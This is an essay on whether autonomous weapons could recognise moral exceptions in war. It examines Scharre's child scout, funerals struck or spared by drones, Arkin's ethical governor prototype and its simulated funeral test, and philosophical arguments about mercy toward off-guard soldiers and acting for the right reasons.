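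Corn, Blank and colleagues (2013) disagree with both the ICRC and Goodman. In *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule*, they hold that the law authorises lethal force as a first resort against enemy belligerents until they are hors de combat. In a reply to Goodman, the same four lawyers accuse him of conflating law and policy.

The critics' view seems a somewhat safer account of what states have agreed to. The treaties spell out many smaller duties, and would probably spell out a general duty to capture if states had meant to accept one. But the two sides may be closer in practice than they sound. The ICRC records that its experts split over Part IX, yet none of them claimed that soldiers must accept greater risks to spare a lawful target, or that soldiers may kill one when there is manifestly no need.

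The dispute leaves the girl's case partly unsettled. A soldier can easily catch a five-year-old, and the team would have lost little secrecy by leaving cover, since the farmer had already seen them. On Goodman's view, this counts heavily against shooting her. But seizing a child in sight of her village might have brought the angry crowd out sooner. If seizing her would have put the soldiers in more danger, even the ICRC would not require them to try. Its rule concerns the least harmful way of stopping her, and does not oblige soldiers to let her finish her report. When Scharre's team talked it over later, they knew she had been scouting, but they still did not consider shooting her.

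### What a machine that obeys the law would do

Scharre states his conclusion about machines in two ways. In the book, he writes that a machine programmed to kill lawful enemy combatants would have attacked the girl. In the talk, he claims that a machine programmed to comply with the laws of war would have killed her, and Freethink quotes him saying the same of a robot built to "comply perfectly". The book's version is better, because a machine that never fires also complies perfectly. A law-abiding machine would endanger the girl only if its designers programmed it to attack whenever the law permits.

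The table compares what a perfectly law-abiding machine could do with what Scharre's team thought right.

| What the machine knows | Under the ICRC's and Goodman's reading | Under Schmitt's and Corn and colleagues' reading | Scharre's team |
|---|---|---|---|
| She may or may not have a radio | Must presume she is protected | Must presume she is protected | Don't shoot |
| She is reporting, and soldiers could safely catch her | Must not kill her | May kill her | Don't shoot; perhaps seize and search her |
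| She is reporting, and catching her would endanger soldiers | May kill her | May kill her | Don't shoot |

The last row is where both readings of the law fall short of what the soldiers thought right.

An armed drone cannot seize a child, so the ICRC's reading also raises the question of whose options count, which soldiers seldom face. If only the drone's own options count, killing her may be the least harmful way it can stop her report, and the restraint disappears. If the whole force's options count, the drone should alert soldiers who could catch her. The second interpretation is more sensible, because otherwise an army could escape the duty by buying machines that can only kill. The exception for danger to the attackers would also apply less often to a machine operating alone, because it has no crew to protect.

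The ICRC did not intend Part IX as a formula, because it considers it impossible to fix in advance the precise amount of force for each situation and does not want inflexible standards to replace a commander's judgement. This makes its reading harder to program than Schmitt's. It is also more humane, since Schmitt's reading allows the machine to kill the girl in two of the three situations.

Commanders can act before the lawyers agree. The ICRC notes that rules of engagement sometimes prohibit lethal force against people taking a direct part in hostilities. Those rules could include an instruction to spare children like this one, if someone can work out what to write.

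### Three rules and a child with a bomb

A rule that spares the girl on the mountain also has to deal with children sent to kill. The Vietnam veteran's story of the two girls with bombs is a useful test, though it is thinly sourced. It may also be unrepresentative, because soldiers who shot two girls in the same circumstances and found no bombs would have had much less reason to tell anyone.

The simplest rule is never to fire on children. It would spare the girl in Scharre's account, and a machine could apply it fairly easily there, since a five-year-old is hard to mistake for an adult. The rule would probably have got soldiers killed in Vietnam, so it suits a machine operating alone much better than a soldier.

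A less absolute rule would allow firing on a child only to stop an immediate threat. This would permit the shooting in Vietnam if the soldiers had good reason to believe that the girls were carrying bombs. But the veteran described seeing two children running with their arms out. The rule gives the right answer once soldiers know whether the girls are carrying bombs, but it offers little help before then.

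Whether the rule protects Scharre's girl depends on what "immediate" means, because she threatened the soldiers only through the fighters who came after her. If that kind of threat counts as immediate, the rule may allow soldiers to shoot her, but if it doesn't, the rule also protects a child who is correcting mortar fire onto a trapped platoon. The ICRC's experts compared the woman who peeked into the building to a "fire control system", the part of a weapon that aims it, and the comparison also fits the child directing the mortars. Many people would find that child's case harder than the case of Scharre's girl, although both children are talking into a radio, because the shells will land within seconds and silencing her might stop the next ones.

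The law of distinction is a poor guide to these cases. Under the ICRC's exception, a girl who doesn't know there is a bomb in her bag keeps her protection from direct attack, just as the unwitting driver does. Soldiers who wanted to destroy the bomb would have to weigh her death as incidental harm. Scharre's girl probably loses her protection, although a radio is far less dangerous than a bomb. If captors tell a girl about the bomb and threaten to kill her family unless she carries it, she may lose her protection too. The legal status of a girl carrying a bomb therefore depends on what she knows, which soldiers cannot see, even though she is equally dangerous to them either way.

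Soldiers could also follow a rule to withdraw where possible. Scharre's team could have left when the farmer saw them, which would have spared the girl and perhaps avoided the firefight, but only by abandoning their watch on the border. Following the rule therefore requires a judgement about how much the mission is worth. Withdrawal also fails if a child is already running at the soldiers from close by, or if they are guarding people who cannot move. A drone can fly away, so a machine on its own would lose little beyond the mission by following the rule.

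Capture has the opposite weakness. Seizing and searching the child, as Scharre's team considered doing in future, would have worked well on the mountain, but it is about the most dangerous thing a soldier could do with a child who may be wearing a bomb.

The best rule combines parts of all three. It forbids firing on a child unless she is about to cause someone's death or serious injury, and no warning, barrier, retreat or capture would prevent it at a reasonable risk to other people. This rule spares Scharre's girl, because the soldiers could leave, or deal with the fighters when they came. It permits the shooting in Vietnam if the soldiers had strong enough reason to suspect a bomb and no time for anything else.

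The threshold from the previous section helps when someone poses a threat through other people. Suppose that six soldiers are on the mountain and that the girl's report raises each one's risk of death by ten percentage points. The expected loss from leaving her alone, *T*, is 0.6 lives. If she is too young to be responsible for her actions, the wrong of killing her, *K*, is 1. Because *K* is greater than *T*, no degree of certainty about the radio would justify shooting her. If a child is directing mortar fire at 30 soldiers and adds the same risk to each, *T* is 3 and the threshold falls to 1/3. That threshold is probably too permissive, like the earlier figures for nonresponsible children, but the calculation distinguishes the two children without a special rule about radios.

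Someone still has to supply the numbers for the combined rule. On the mountain, that would have meant estimating how many fighters were nearby, whether they already knew the team's position from the farmer, and how much the girl's report would add, all while the chirping still sounded like a whistle. A commander can decide beforehand how much risk soldiers should accept for a child's sake and when to give up a mission, but the chance that a particular child is carrying a bomb has to be judged on the spot. If that estimate is wrong, the rule can give the wrong answer.

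Scharre's case only weakly supports Sharkey's claim that nobody can write such exceptions down. In his talk, Scharre calls it "a relatively simple situation", and a short rule covers it. The soldiers did not need the rule because shooting the girl never occurred to them. A machine that attacks lawful targets by default would spare her only if someone had thought of children like her before deploying it.

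## Insurgents at a funeral

Sharkey's second example, insurgents burying their dead, closely resembles an event in Afghanistan three years before he published it. Arkin and two colleagues also tested the ethical governor on a simulated funeral in 2009, so there is a real program to examine for this exception.

### Afghanistan, July 2006

An American Predator drone filmed a large group of men standing in rows near a vehicle. According to NBC News' *U.S. passes up chance to strike Taliban*, intelligence officers put their number at about 190, and the military had positively identified them as Taliban, including some high-level leaders. The drone was armed and the officers were ready to fire, but they did not. Agence France-Presse (2006), in *US Military Says It Refrained From Attack On Taliban At Funeral*, put the number at about 100 and quoted a military statement calling the group a "tactically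 viable enemy target".

The officers told NBC News that the rules of engagement prohibited targeting a cemetery. The military's statement confirmed that the men were in a cemetery, where they were probably holding a funeral for insurgents whom coalition forces had killed nearby that day. It said that "a decision was made not to strike" them at that place and time but, as CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban* pointed out, gave no reason. It did end by claiming that coalition forces hold themselves to a higher moral standard than their enemies.

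If the officers are right, a rule already forbade the strike, so nobody watching the drone's pictures had to judge whether bombing a funeral was wrong. The commanders' wording suggests somebody made a choice. Both accounts could be true, since the military can waive its rules of engagement for a valuable enough target. Officials told NBC News that it had done so a month earlier to kill Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, although commanders did not know who else was in the house with him. Three women died in that strike. Someone senior may therefore have considered waiving the rule at the cemetery and refused.

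Jack Jacobs, a retired colonel who commented on the case for television, said that the rules generally prohibited attacks on religious sites but did not rule out attacks on religious gatherings. If he was right, the men were protected only because the funeral was in a cemetery.

The Americans lost their target because they waited. A Telegraph report that redtailblogger (2006) reposted describes officers watching the fighters split into groups too small for the drone to attack. Lieutenant Colonel David Morrison of Army intelligence complained to NBC News that the men "lived to fight another day".

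His complaint has some force, because these men were fighters and might go on to kill people. The best reason to spare them is probably that every community has to bury its dead, and an army that bombs burials makes them dangerous for families as well as fighters. Two other reasons are weaker. The men posed no threat at the graveside, but neither do fighters eating dinner, so this reason covers far more than funerals. Respect for the graves would explain the rule Jacobs described, but it would allow an attack on the same men if they buried their friends in a field. The Taliban did not show the same restraint. The day before the military issued its statement, a suicide bomber killed six people at the funeral of an Afghan provincial governor. But families still benefit if only one side spares funerals.

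### South Waziristan, June 2009

On 23 June 2009 missiles hit a funeral in Makeen, a village in the Pakistani tribal area of South Waziristan. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Witnesses speak out* (2012) attributes the attack to CIA drones and says 5,000 people attended. They had come to bury Wali Mehsud, a mid-ranking Taliban commander whom a drone strike had killed earlier that day.

Joby Warrick, a Washington Post correspondent, told the Bureau that the CIA had planned the two strikes together, expecting Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, to come out of hiding for the commander's funeral. Airwars, which records civilian harm, notes in its entry on the earlier strike that the commander reportedly died "as bait for a bigger fish". The plan failed. Pakistani intelligence officials told The Washington Times (2009) that Mehsud had visited the village but left before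 the missiles hit, while a Taliban aide, Qari Hussain, said he had never been near it.

Nobody has established how many people died. The next day, openDemocracy's *US drone strikes kill scores in South Waziristan* summarised the first reports, which ranged from 45 to 70 deaths. The Pakistani officials said 80 people had died, including several senior militants. Hussain said the attack had killed five of his colleagues and 45 villagers. The Bureau later counted as many as 83 dead, including 18 to 45 civilians. Airwars estimates 18 to 50 civilian deaths, reportedly including ten children, in an entry updated in May 2026. It also records that some reports named Hussain himself among the dead, although he was talking to journalists the next day, so lists of the militants killed deserve little trust.

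The CIA knew this was a funeral. By Warrick's account, it attacked because it understood that a leader would come to mourn one of his commanders, and that funerals there usually take place within hours of a death. The CIA planned the killing using the kind of insight into other people's intentions that Sharkey thought machines lacked. Warrick doubted that the planners gave much thought to the moral consequences, beyond wanting to limit the deaths of women and children.

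The Makeen strike shows that people who recognise a funeral do not always hold their fire. It is not a pure exception case, because the villagers' deaths are reason enough to condemn it. The two decisions came from different organisations in different countries, and the CIA was pursuing a much more valuable target, so they are weak evidence of how often people get such cases right.

### How the ethical governor decides

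Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built a prototype of the governor at the Georgia Institute of Technology with support from the US Army. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits. The software sits between the program that proposes a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. It checks each proposed attack in four steps.

1. It gathers evidence. The robot's perception system assigns a possible target to a class, such as combatant, with a certainty *λ*. The software combines this with mission data and intelligence from outside to produce logical assertions, such as "target is within the kill zone". If *λ* is below a threshold *τ*, which people set before the mission, the robot may not attack.
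2. It checks the prohibitions. Some come from the laws of war and stay in long-term memory, where changing them requires permission from two people. Others come from the rules of engagement for the particular mission. If even one prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack and reports which one it was.
3. It checks the obligations, which are orders to attack certain kinds of target. At least one must apply, or the governor blocks the attack.
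4. It looks for a weapon and a release point. Starting with the most effective weapon, it discards every release point that would violate a prohibition, estimates the carnage from each of the others, and keeps the lowest. If that is still too much for the importance of the target, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon will do, it blocks the attack.

An attack therefore reaches the fourth step only if *λ* ≥ *τ*, every prohibition is false and at least one obligation is true. The threshold *τ* serves the same purpose as the firing threshold in the case of the child with the rifle, but the prototype's designers give no formula for setting it.

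The obligations partly answer the worry that a machine would kill everyone the law allows it to kill. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, insist that "permissibility alone is inadequate" and that a robot may kill only when its orders oblige it to. Before each mission, an operator must read every such order and tick a box to accept it. This protects less when the orders are broad. One in the prototype reads "Enemy convoys must be engaged". An equally broad order to attack all enemy fighters would nearly restore the behaviour that Arkin and his colleagues wanted to avoid.

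For the fourth step, the designers rated the military necessity of a target from 1 to 5 and set how much collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property) each rating would justify.

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
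| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

These ratings and the weapon statistics are hypothetical. In the designers' example, a 500-pound bomb is 90% effective against a small convoy but can harm noncombatants within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire missile is 20% effective and endangers noncombatants only within 20 feet. The table has no category above "high", so a target rated 5 can justify any number of civilian deaths.

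The fourth step is used in one of the designers' test scenarios, where a drone finds an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor finds a release point for the 500-pound bomb that leaves both buildings undamaged but may kill the people in the taxi. The program allows the strike because the table permits limited collateral damage for that target.

### The simulated funeral

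In the designers' first scenario, a simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs searches for enemy forces along a set route. It may attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. In one zone it finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The program that controls the drone proposes an attack because, for this demonstration, the designers had set it to attack every enemy it identified.

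The governor generates assertions including these four:

- The target is within a kill zone.
- The perception system has identified the target as an enemy.
- The target is near a cultural landmark.
- The target is a muster.

It then checks them against its prohibitions. One of these applies when a target is identified as an enemy and close to a cultural landmark, and the designers had classed the cemetery as a landmark. The governor blocks the attack and reports the reason, without going on to check the obligations or choose a weapon.

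That is the right answer, but nothing in the program represents a funeral. None of the four assertions refers to a body, a grave or mourning, and the governor would also have blocked the attack if the soldiers had been cleaning their rifles in the cemetery. The cemetery is a proxy, a feature a machine can detect in place of the one that matters morally. It is convenient because cemeteries do not move and an officer can mark them on a map before the mission.

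The coded rule is also stricter than the law the designers based it on. They describe the law as prohibiting attacks on cultural property, such as buildings dedicated to religion or art. The code bans attacking any enemy near such property, even with a weapon that would leave it undamaged, and this added restriction is why the men at the simulated funeral are spared.

In 2006 the American military may have relied on the same proxy. If the officers' account is right and Jacobs described the rules correctly, the soldiers' orders also protected the place rather than the ceremony. But the people watching the drone's pictures had worked out that they were probably looking at a funeral, and somebody in the chain of command could set the rule aside. They could have noticed if the rule was producing a bad result, which the governor cannot do.

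### Two changes to the scene

Suppose the same men hold the same funeral in an open field. The target is still an enemy muster in the kill zone, but it is no longer near a landmark, so none of the scenario's prohibitions applies and the governor moves on to the obligations. The designers authorise the drone to attack musters but do not quote an order to do so, so suppose there is one like the order about convoys. If no civilians are nearby, the expected collateral damage is nil. The table then permits the attack even at the lowest level of military necessity, and the governor lets the drone bomb the funeral.

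This could easily happen in practice. CBS News described the 2006 photograph as showing men in "an open area of land", so the cemetery was evidently not obvious from the picture. The program would classify an unmapped country graveyard as a field.

The same applies to a funeral procession on the road. The Washington Times reported that the missiles at Makeen struck a procession. If the procession had not been near a landmark, the governor would have gone on to weigh the expected civilian deaths against the target's importance, a number that somebody would have chosen before the mission. If Baitullah Mehsud had been rated 5, the table would have allowed the strike however many villagers were expected to die. At a rating of 4, it would have forbidden the strike if the program classed the expected deaths as high.

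In 2004, American troops in Najaf, Iraq, fought Shiite guerrillas who were hiding among the graves of a cemetery, in tunnels they had filled with weapons. The law generally allows soldiers to fire back at enemies who fight from such a place. But however many soldiers were in danger, the governor would block an attack on them at the second step, because the fighters are near a cultural landmark.

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan allow a human, but never the robot, to override a prohibition, and that person must explicitly accept responsibility. Following the philosopher Michael Walzer, they reserve this power for an "imminent catastrophe" that might justify breaking the laws of war. An officer who lets the drone return fire at Najaf, however, breaks no law and is only correcting a badly written rule. Arkin and colleagues do expect such faults, which they call a "representational deficiency" in the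 constraints. An officer with a working radio link and enough time can use an override to fix one, but a robot with a dependable human supervisor has less need of its own judgement.

If the machine could only veto attacks, the missing rule about funerals in fields would do less harm, because a person would still have to order the attack. The block at Najaf would be just as dangerous for the soldiers.

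### A rule about funerals

An obvious repair is to forbid attacks on an identified enemy who is attending a funeral and not firing. The old rule about landmarks could also allow attacks on people who are firing. With these changes, the governor protects the funeral in the field and allows soldiers to fire back at Najaf.

Then some of the mourners fire their rifles into the air to honour the dead. Because they are firing, neither prohibition applies, and the governor allows the attack. The repaired rules therefore fail to protect men in the cemetery whom the original rule would have protected.

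The exception could be limited to people who are firing at somebody. This would protect mourners firing a salute, if the machine can tell where their rifles are pointing. But it would also protect a man who stands among them and uses a radio to direct mortar fire at soldiers a mile away, because he isn't firing at anyone himself.

The table compares the published rule with the first repair. "Allows" means that the rule permits an attack if the robot has orders to attack such targets and the expected collateral damage is acceptable.

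| Scene | Published rule | First repair | What seems right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funeral in a cemetery | Blocks | Blocks | Hold fire |
| Funeral in an open field | Allows | Blocks | Hold fire |
| Fighters shooting at soldiers from a cemetery | Blocks | Allows | Return fire if necessary |
| Mourners firing a salute in a cemetery | Blocks | Allows | Hold fire |
| Man at a cemetery funeral directing mortar fire | Blocks | Blocks | Stop him, if other mourners can be spared |

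A programmer could also add a clause for the man with the radio. The central dispute about codifying these cases is whether such repairs would ever end. Each repair so far has also required the machine to detect something harder. The machine needs only a map to apply the published rule, but it must recognise a funeral to apply the first repair, and tell a salute from an attack to apply the exception for the salute.

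Recognising a funeral from the air is difficult for people too. In 2006, according to their statement, the Americans watched the men for "a significant period of time" but concluded only that a funeral was likely. A machine would presumably look for a body, an open grave or men standing in rows, but each is another proxy for a funeral. Men in rows might be listening to orders, and insurgents could carry weapons in a coffin. Current software might do reasonably well with such clues, though it would also need the information that people had died nearby that morning.

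Opponents would also adapt to such a rule. NBC News noted that the military guards its rules of engagement closely because enemies who learn them can change their tactics to become harder to target. Fighters who discovered that drones never attacked near graves could hold all their meetings in cemeteries. They could exploit a human commander's rule in the same way, but a commander who notices can change the order, whereas the governor will keep blocking attacks until somebody rewrites the rule.

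### What the governor takes for granted

Sharkey objects that the governor leaves out the hardest part of the problem. In 2012 he called it a "back-end system" that depends entirely on information from other systems, which nobody had yet developed. It has no sensors of its own and cannot tell the difference between a combatant and a civilian, or between "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank". In the simulated funeral, the robot has already identified the mourners as enemy soldiers before the governor starts. Sharkey also says that the governor has no inference engine. If he means the prototype, that is too strong, because the prototype contains a program for evaluating logical rules, though it has nothing resembling common sense.

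He also distinguishes between an easy and a hard problem of proportionality. The easy problem is to choose and aim the weapon to reduce collateral damage, and he points out that the American military already had software for this. In his example, choosing a different bomb for a strike near a school might mean that 50 children are killed instead of 200. The hard problem is whether to attack at all. The governor's search for a release point addresses the easy problem. People made the difficult judgements behind its table when they rated the target and decided how many deaths each rating would justify, so the table does not itself solve the hard problem.

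Sharkey borrows another criticism from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained that researchers name parts of their programs after what they hope the program will do, such as "UNDERSTAND". McDermott suggested using a name like "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that the program understood. The same criticism applies to the governor's assertion "target is discriminated". If it were named "G0034", readers would want to know what makes it true, which in the prototype is a simulated perception system.

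Arkin had conceded much of this in advance. He, Ulam and Duncan describe accurate discrimination as "a major assumption" of their research. They believe it will eventually be possible, and they offer the governor as a way to act ethically on the information once it is available. In *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, the security writer Schneier (2008) quotes an earlier report in which Arkin calls his work "very preliminary and subject to major revision". Researchers can reasonably develop one component before the others exist, so Sharkey's objection is a strong reason not to deploy the governor but a much weaker reason not to study it.

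The funeral in the field is a more serious problem, because it remains even if Arkin's assumption is true. Suppose the drone's sensors are perfect and establish with certainty that all 190 men are Taliban and no civilians are present. The published rules then allow the drone to kill all of them. Less reliable sensors might have left *λ* below the threshold and prevented the attack. Better discrimination helps civilians at the funeral but makes an attack on the fighters more likely.

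Arkin told Robohub, a robotics website, that the logic in his system "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". That fits the rule about hospitals, which the designers could take almost directly from the laws of war. They had no similar text for insurgents at a funeral, whom the law of distinction probably does not protect, so the prototype protects them only when they bury their dead near a landmark.

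## A soldier caught off guard

Some soldiers have refused to shoot a lone enemy soldier caught off guard, such as one taking a bath. He is a lawful target, he has not surrendered, and he will probably fight again tomorrow. Bombing a funeral endangers families as well as fighters, but shooting him doesn't carry that risk.

Michael Walzer retells several of these refusals in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), a book that shaped the modern ethics of war. Philosophers call them "naked soldier" cases, though most of the soldiers were clothed.

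In *Looking back on the Spanish war* (1943), George Orwell describes going out before dawn with another man to snipe at the Fascist trenches near Huesca. They stayed too long and were still in a ditch at daylight, about a hundred yards from the enemy, with two hundred yards of open ground behind them. When Republican aircraft flew over, a man jumped out of the trench and ran along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire. He admits that he was a poor shot and was thinking mainly about getting back while the Fascists watched the aircraft, but he also held back partly because of the trousers. He had come to shoot "Fascists", but this man was "visibly a fellow-creature, similar to yourself".

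Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer in the First World War, had a better shot. He was watching an Austrian trench from a hidden position when a young officer lit a cigarette. Lussu could not bring himself to kill a man who was smoking, and the corporal beside him refused too. The poet Robert Graves, serving in the British army, saw a German bathing and disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed his rifle to a sergeant, who killed the German.

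Orwell thought his story demonstrated "nothing very much", because such things happen all the time in every war, though nobody knows how often. Walzer cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that most American front-line soldiers in the Second World War never fired their guns, but other scholars dispute it, and soldiers may fail to fire out of fear rather than mercy. Armies can also discourage mercy. The Past's *Mercy*, a review of a book by Nolan, describes how the glorification of killers such as the Soviet sniper Vasily Zaitsev has pressured later soldiers to be equally ruthless.

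### Whether a soldier should spare him

The Past's *War Classics* quotes Walzer's rule that "soldiers are subject to attack at any time". Under this rule, a man gives up his right not to be killed when he becomes a fighter, and he does not regain it while he is bathing. Walzer understands why someone would hesitate to shoot an enemy who is washing or smoking, since he looks like a man and not a threat, but does not think the hesitation creates a duty to spare him. On this reading, Orwell did something admirable but optional, which philosophers call supererogatory, and Graves's sergeant did nothing wrong.

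The philosopher Larry May thinks the sergeant should have held his fire. In *Killing Naked Soldiers*, May (2005) argues that the traditional principle of discrimination draws no clear and morally relevant line between people who fight and people who don't. His later book bases the line on vulnerability, meaning how well someone can defend himself. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *War Crimes and Just War* explains, this makes the bather a noncombatant while he is undressed and unarmed. May accepts that the bather will probably be a combatant again very soon, but doesn't think this justifies shooting him now.

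May grounds this in a duty of humaneness, which the reviewer calls "hopelessly vague on its own". May's procedure for applying the duty is more definite. In an emergency, a soldier may go by whether someone is a soldier or a civilian, but when he has time to think, he should consider how vulnerable the person is. A sniper watching a bather usually has time. May expects that soldiers who thought more would normally shoot less, because compassion would offset feelings such as revenge. A machine has no compassion, but there is also less reason to let it use the cruder test, since it could assess vulnerability in a fraction of a second if its sensors supplied the facts.

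Daniel Restrepo defended a similar duty in *In Defense of Mercy* (2020), and Zając replied in *Spare Not a Naked Soldier*. As Zając reads him, Restrepo would protect an enemy who is doing something of no military value and wrongly believes he is safe. Orwell's man fits this description badly, because he was presumably carrying a message to an officer and probably knew he was in danger as he ran along the top of a trench in full view of the enemy. If it was right to spare him, Restrepo's two conditions do not explain why.

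Zając argues against both conditions. A soldier who can do nothing about the drone above him may still be killing villagers, so being vulnerable does not make him harmless. Surprising an enemy is also one of the main aims of strategy and protects the attacker's own troops. As for military value, a soldier who washes and sleeps is maintaining a military asset, much as he does when he cleans his rifle. Zając compares him to a driver who has stopped at a red light but has not given up his journey.

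Zając adds that if being half an hour from the fighting were enough to protect a bather, it would also have to protect troops moving towards the front and generals planning next month's offensive. He imagines a sniper watching two men in a trench, one cleaning his rifle and the other showering. Under Restrepo's proposal, the first man might gain protection when he put down the rifle and lit a cigarette, then lose it when he glanced across no man's land.

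These are good reasons not to give bathers the same legal protection as prisoners and the wounded. Zając also argues that an individual soldier's mercy is supererogatory only if he alone bears the extra risk. When he lets an enemy go, he usually passes the risk on to comrades and civilians who have not agreed to it, which Zając considers impermissible. On this view, Lussu failed in his duty to his own side.

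The threshold formula from the case of the child with the rifle gives a rough idea of how much was at stake. Nobody doubts that the bather is an enemy soldier, so *p* is close to 1, and the formula favours firing when *T*, the expected harm of leaving him alone, exceeds *K*, the wrong of killing him. Suppose that his army has 100,000 soldiers and will kill 10,000 more opponents before the war ends. On average, each soldier then accounts for a tenth of a death, so *T* is 0.1. This average already includes the contribution Zając stresses, which the soldier makes just by being present.

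If the bather is fighting for an unjust cause, Zając in effect sets *K* at zero, since he holds that even a small gain in the defenders' safety justifies killing the bather. May would put *K* much closer to 1. But anyone who puts it above 0.1 should spare the average soldier, so the case for mercy does not need a principle as strong as May's. The case for mercy is weaker if the bather is a skilled sniper or the general in charge of an offensive. Orwell also had little chance of hitting the man, and a shot could have revealed his position whether or not it hit.

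However, the formula cannot represent Walzer's view that a soldier may either shoot or spare the bather, because its output is always one or the other. A soldier can leave that choice open until he sees the man, but someone who programs an autonomous weapon has to settle it beforehand, even if only by overlooking such cases.

### Being able to change one's mind

Alex Leveringhaus, a political philosopher, thinks this difference matters even if the machine only ever attacks enemy combatants. He defended the importance of human agency in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) and returned to it in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022). Someone who programs a weapon to kill enemy soldiers decides in advance to kill. A soldier with a rifle has also decided in advance, as Orwell had when he crawled into the beet field, but he can change his mind when he sees the person he is about to kill.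 Once nobody is supervising an autonomous weapon, no human can change the decision at that point.

Leveringhaus doubts that a machine could reliably tell combatants from noncombatants, but he sets that doubt aside in his argument, so better sensors would not undermine it.

Older weapons also take away some of this freedom. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell, and would not have seen the bather anyway. A landmine may kill someone years after the person who laid it has changed his mind. If the power to reconsider is what matters, the argument counts against howitzers and mines as well as autonomous weapons. The important differences are then how long the decision stays fixed and what anyone could have seen in the meantime. Leveringhaus does not think the argument makes autonomous weapons morally repugnant.

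Human freedom to depart from a plan can also do harm. Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base in Afghanistan without authorisation and went on a shooting rampage, and prosecutors later charged him with murdering 17 civilians. Leveringhaus mentions Bales while discussing how states compensate victims, but the case is also a problem for his argument from agency, because the freedom that lets a soldier spare someone he has been ordered or permitted to kill also lets him kill against orders.

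An army could let a human supervisor abort a machine's attack but not order a new one. The supervisor could then spare an enemy as Orwell did, but could not use the machine for a massacre like Bales's. This would preserve most of what Leveringhaus values in the freedom to refuse, provided that the supervisor can see details such as a man holding up his trousers and has time to react. It would not show that a machine can judge when to spare someone, because the supervisor would still make that decision.

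### Mercy by rule or by lottery

If no supervisor is available, a programmer could try to build the restraint into the machine, most simply with a rule to hold fire on anyone who is bathing, smoking or half-dressed. That rule would have saved Graves's German. It would also turn one man's occasional mercy into a policy, which makes Zając's complaint about risk to others more serious. Soldiers who knew about the policy and accepted it would have less to complain about, but the enemy might know about it too. Soldiers don't want to be wounded or taken prisoner to gain protection, but as Zając points out, they would gladly light a cigarette for it.

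A lottery would be harder to exploit. If the machine held fire on one in five of the soldiers it caught off guard, chosen at random, about 20 out of 100 would live. On the earlier estimate of a tenth of a death for each soldier spared, this would lead to about two deaths on the machine's own side, compared with ten if it spared everyone. A soldier washing in the open would still have a four-in-five chance of being attacked, so few would do it in the hope of being spared.

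For the bather, depending on human mercy is not so different from facing the machine. He does not know whether the man with the rifle is Graves or the sergeant, and if one soldier in five would spare him, his chances are the same either way.

But the lottery does not supply what Leveringhaus values. The programmer has already decided to kill four out of every five, and nobody reconsiders that decision when a random number determines which four. What moved Orwell would also make no difference, since the machine could spare one man adjusting his trousers and kill the next man doing the same. If the programmer raised the odds of sparing such men, the odds would depend on a rule about trousers, and the lottery would only make the machine break that rule sometimes.

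Randomness would also create a practical problem. Leveringhaus concludes that the main trouble with autonomous weapons at present is their unpredictability. A machine that unpredictably spares people is less alarming than one that unpredictably kills them, but it could still endanger troops who rely on it to guard their position.

Engineers could instead train a machine on cases in which soldiers did and did not fire. It might then respond to details that nobody had listed, as Orwell did. Collecting the examples would be difficult, because armies have little reason to record the enemies their soldiers chose not to shoot. Such a machine could in principle spare the kind of people whom a decent soldier would spare, but no training will be enough if someone must also be free to decide at the moment of killing. Leveringhaus's argument is therefore partly a version of the authority claim.

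### Killing for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) make two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that moral judgement does not reduce to rules a program could follow. The second applies even to a machine that always picks the right target.

1. To act rightly, someone who kills in war must do so for the right reasons.
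2. Acting for a reason requires certain attitudes, such as believing that something counts in favour of the action, and machines do not have them.
3. A machine that kills therefore never does so for the right reasons, which is a moral reason against letting it choose whom to kill.

Purves and colleagues support the first step with an imaginary racist who joins the army in a just war because he wants to kill members of the enemy's ethnic group. He obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets. Most people still find something wrong with what he does, and with an army that knowingly sends him to do it. Purves and colleagues then imagine a sociopath who kills the same people without hatred but does not see the harm he does as a reason to hold back. They think a machine resembles the sociopath because it hates no one but also does not treat a human life as a reason for restraint, even when its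 program makes it hold fire.

The second step depends on disputed philosophy of mind. T. M. Scanlon holds that taking something as a reason is mostly a matter of belief-like attitudes, and Mark Schroeder holds that it involves the consideration striking you as salient. According to the argument, a machine is capable of neither. A critic could reply that a system has something close enough to a belief if it represents a fact and changes its behaviour because of it. The critic would then need to explain why a thermostat does not qualify.

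The first step is disputed too. Leveringhaus distinguishes two traditions of thought about permissible killing. One, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, focuses on the killer's intentions. The other focuses on whether the target has made himself liable to attack, and on that view an agent who cannot bear responsibility may still be allowed to kill him. A philosopher in the second tradition can agree that the racist is a bad man but deny that he wrongs the soldiers he shoots. The argument of Purves and colleagues will therefore mostly persuade people who already think that intentions help determine whether a killing is permissible.

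Purves and colleagues must still account for the many real soldiers who kill out of hatred, for money or because an officer told them to. They acknowledge that some sociopaths get into every army, since it is often hard to screen them out. They reply that foreseeing a few such recruits is different from adopting a policy of fighting wars with them. An army can't avoid recruiting a few, whereas nobody has to deploy autonomous weapons. This answer is reasonable as long as the bad soldiers are few. It is much less convincing for an army that deliberately trains its soldiers to hate the enemy, because that training is also a policy.

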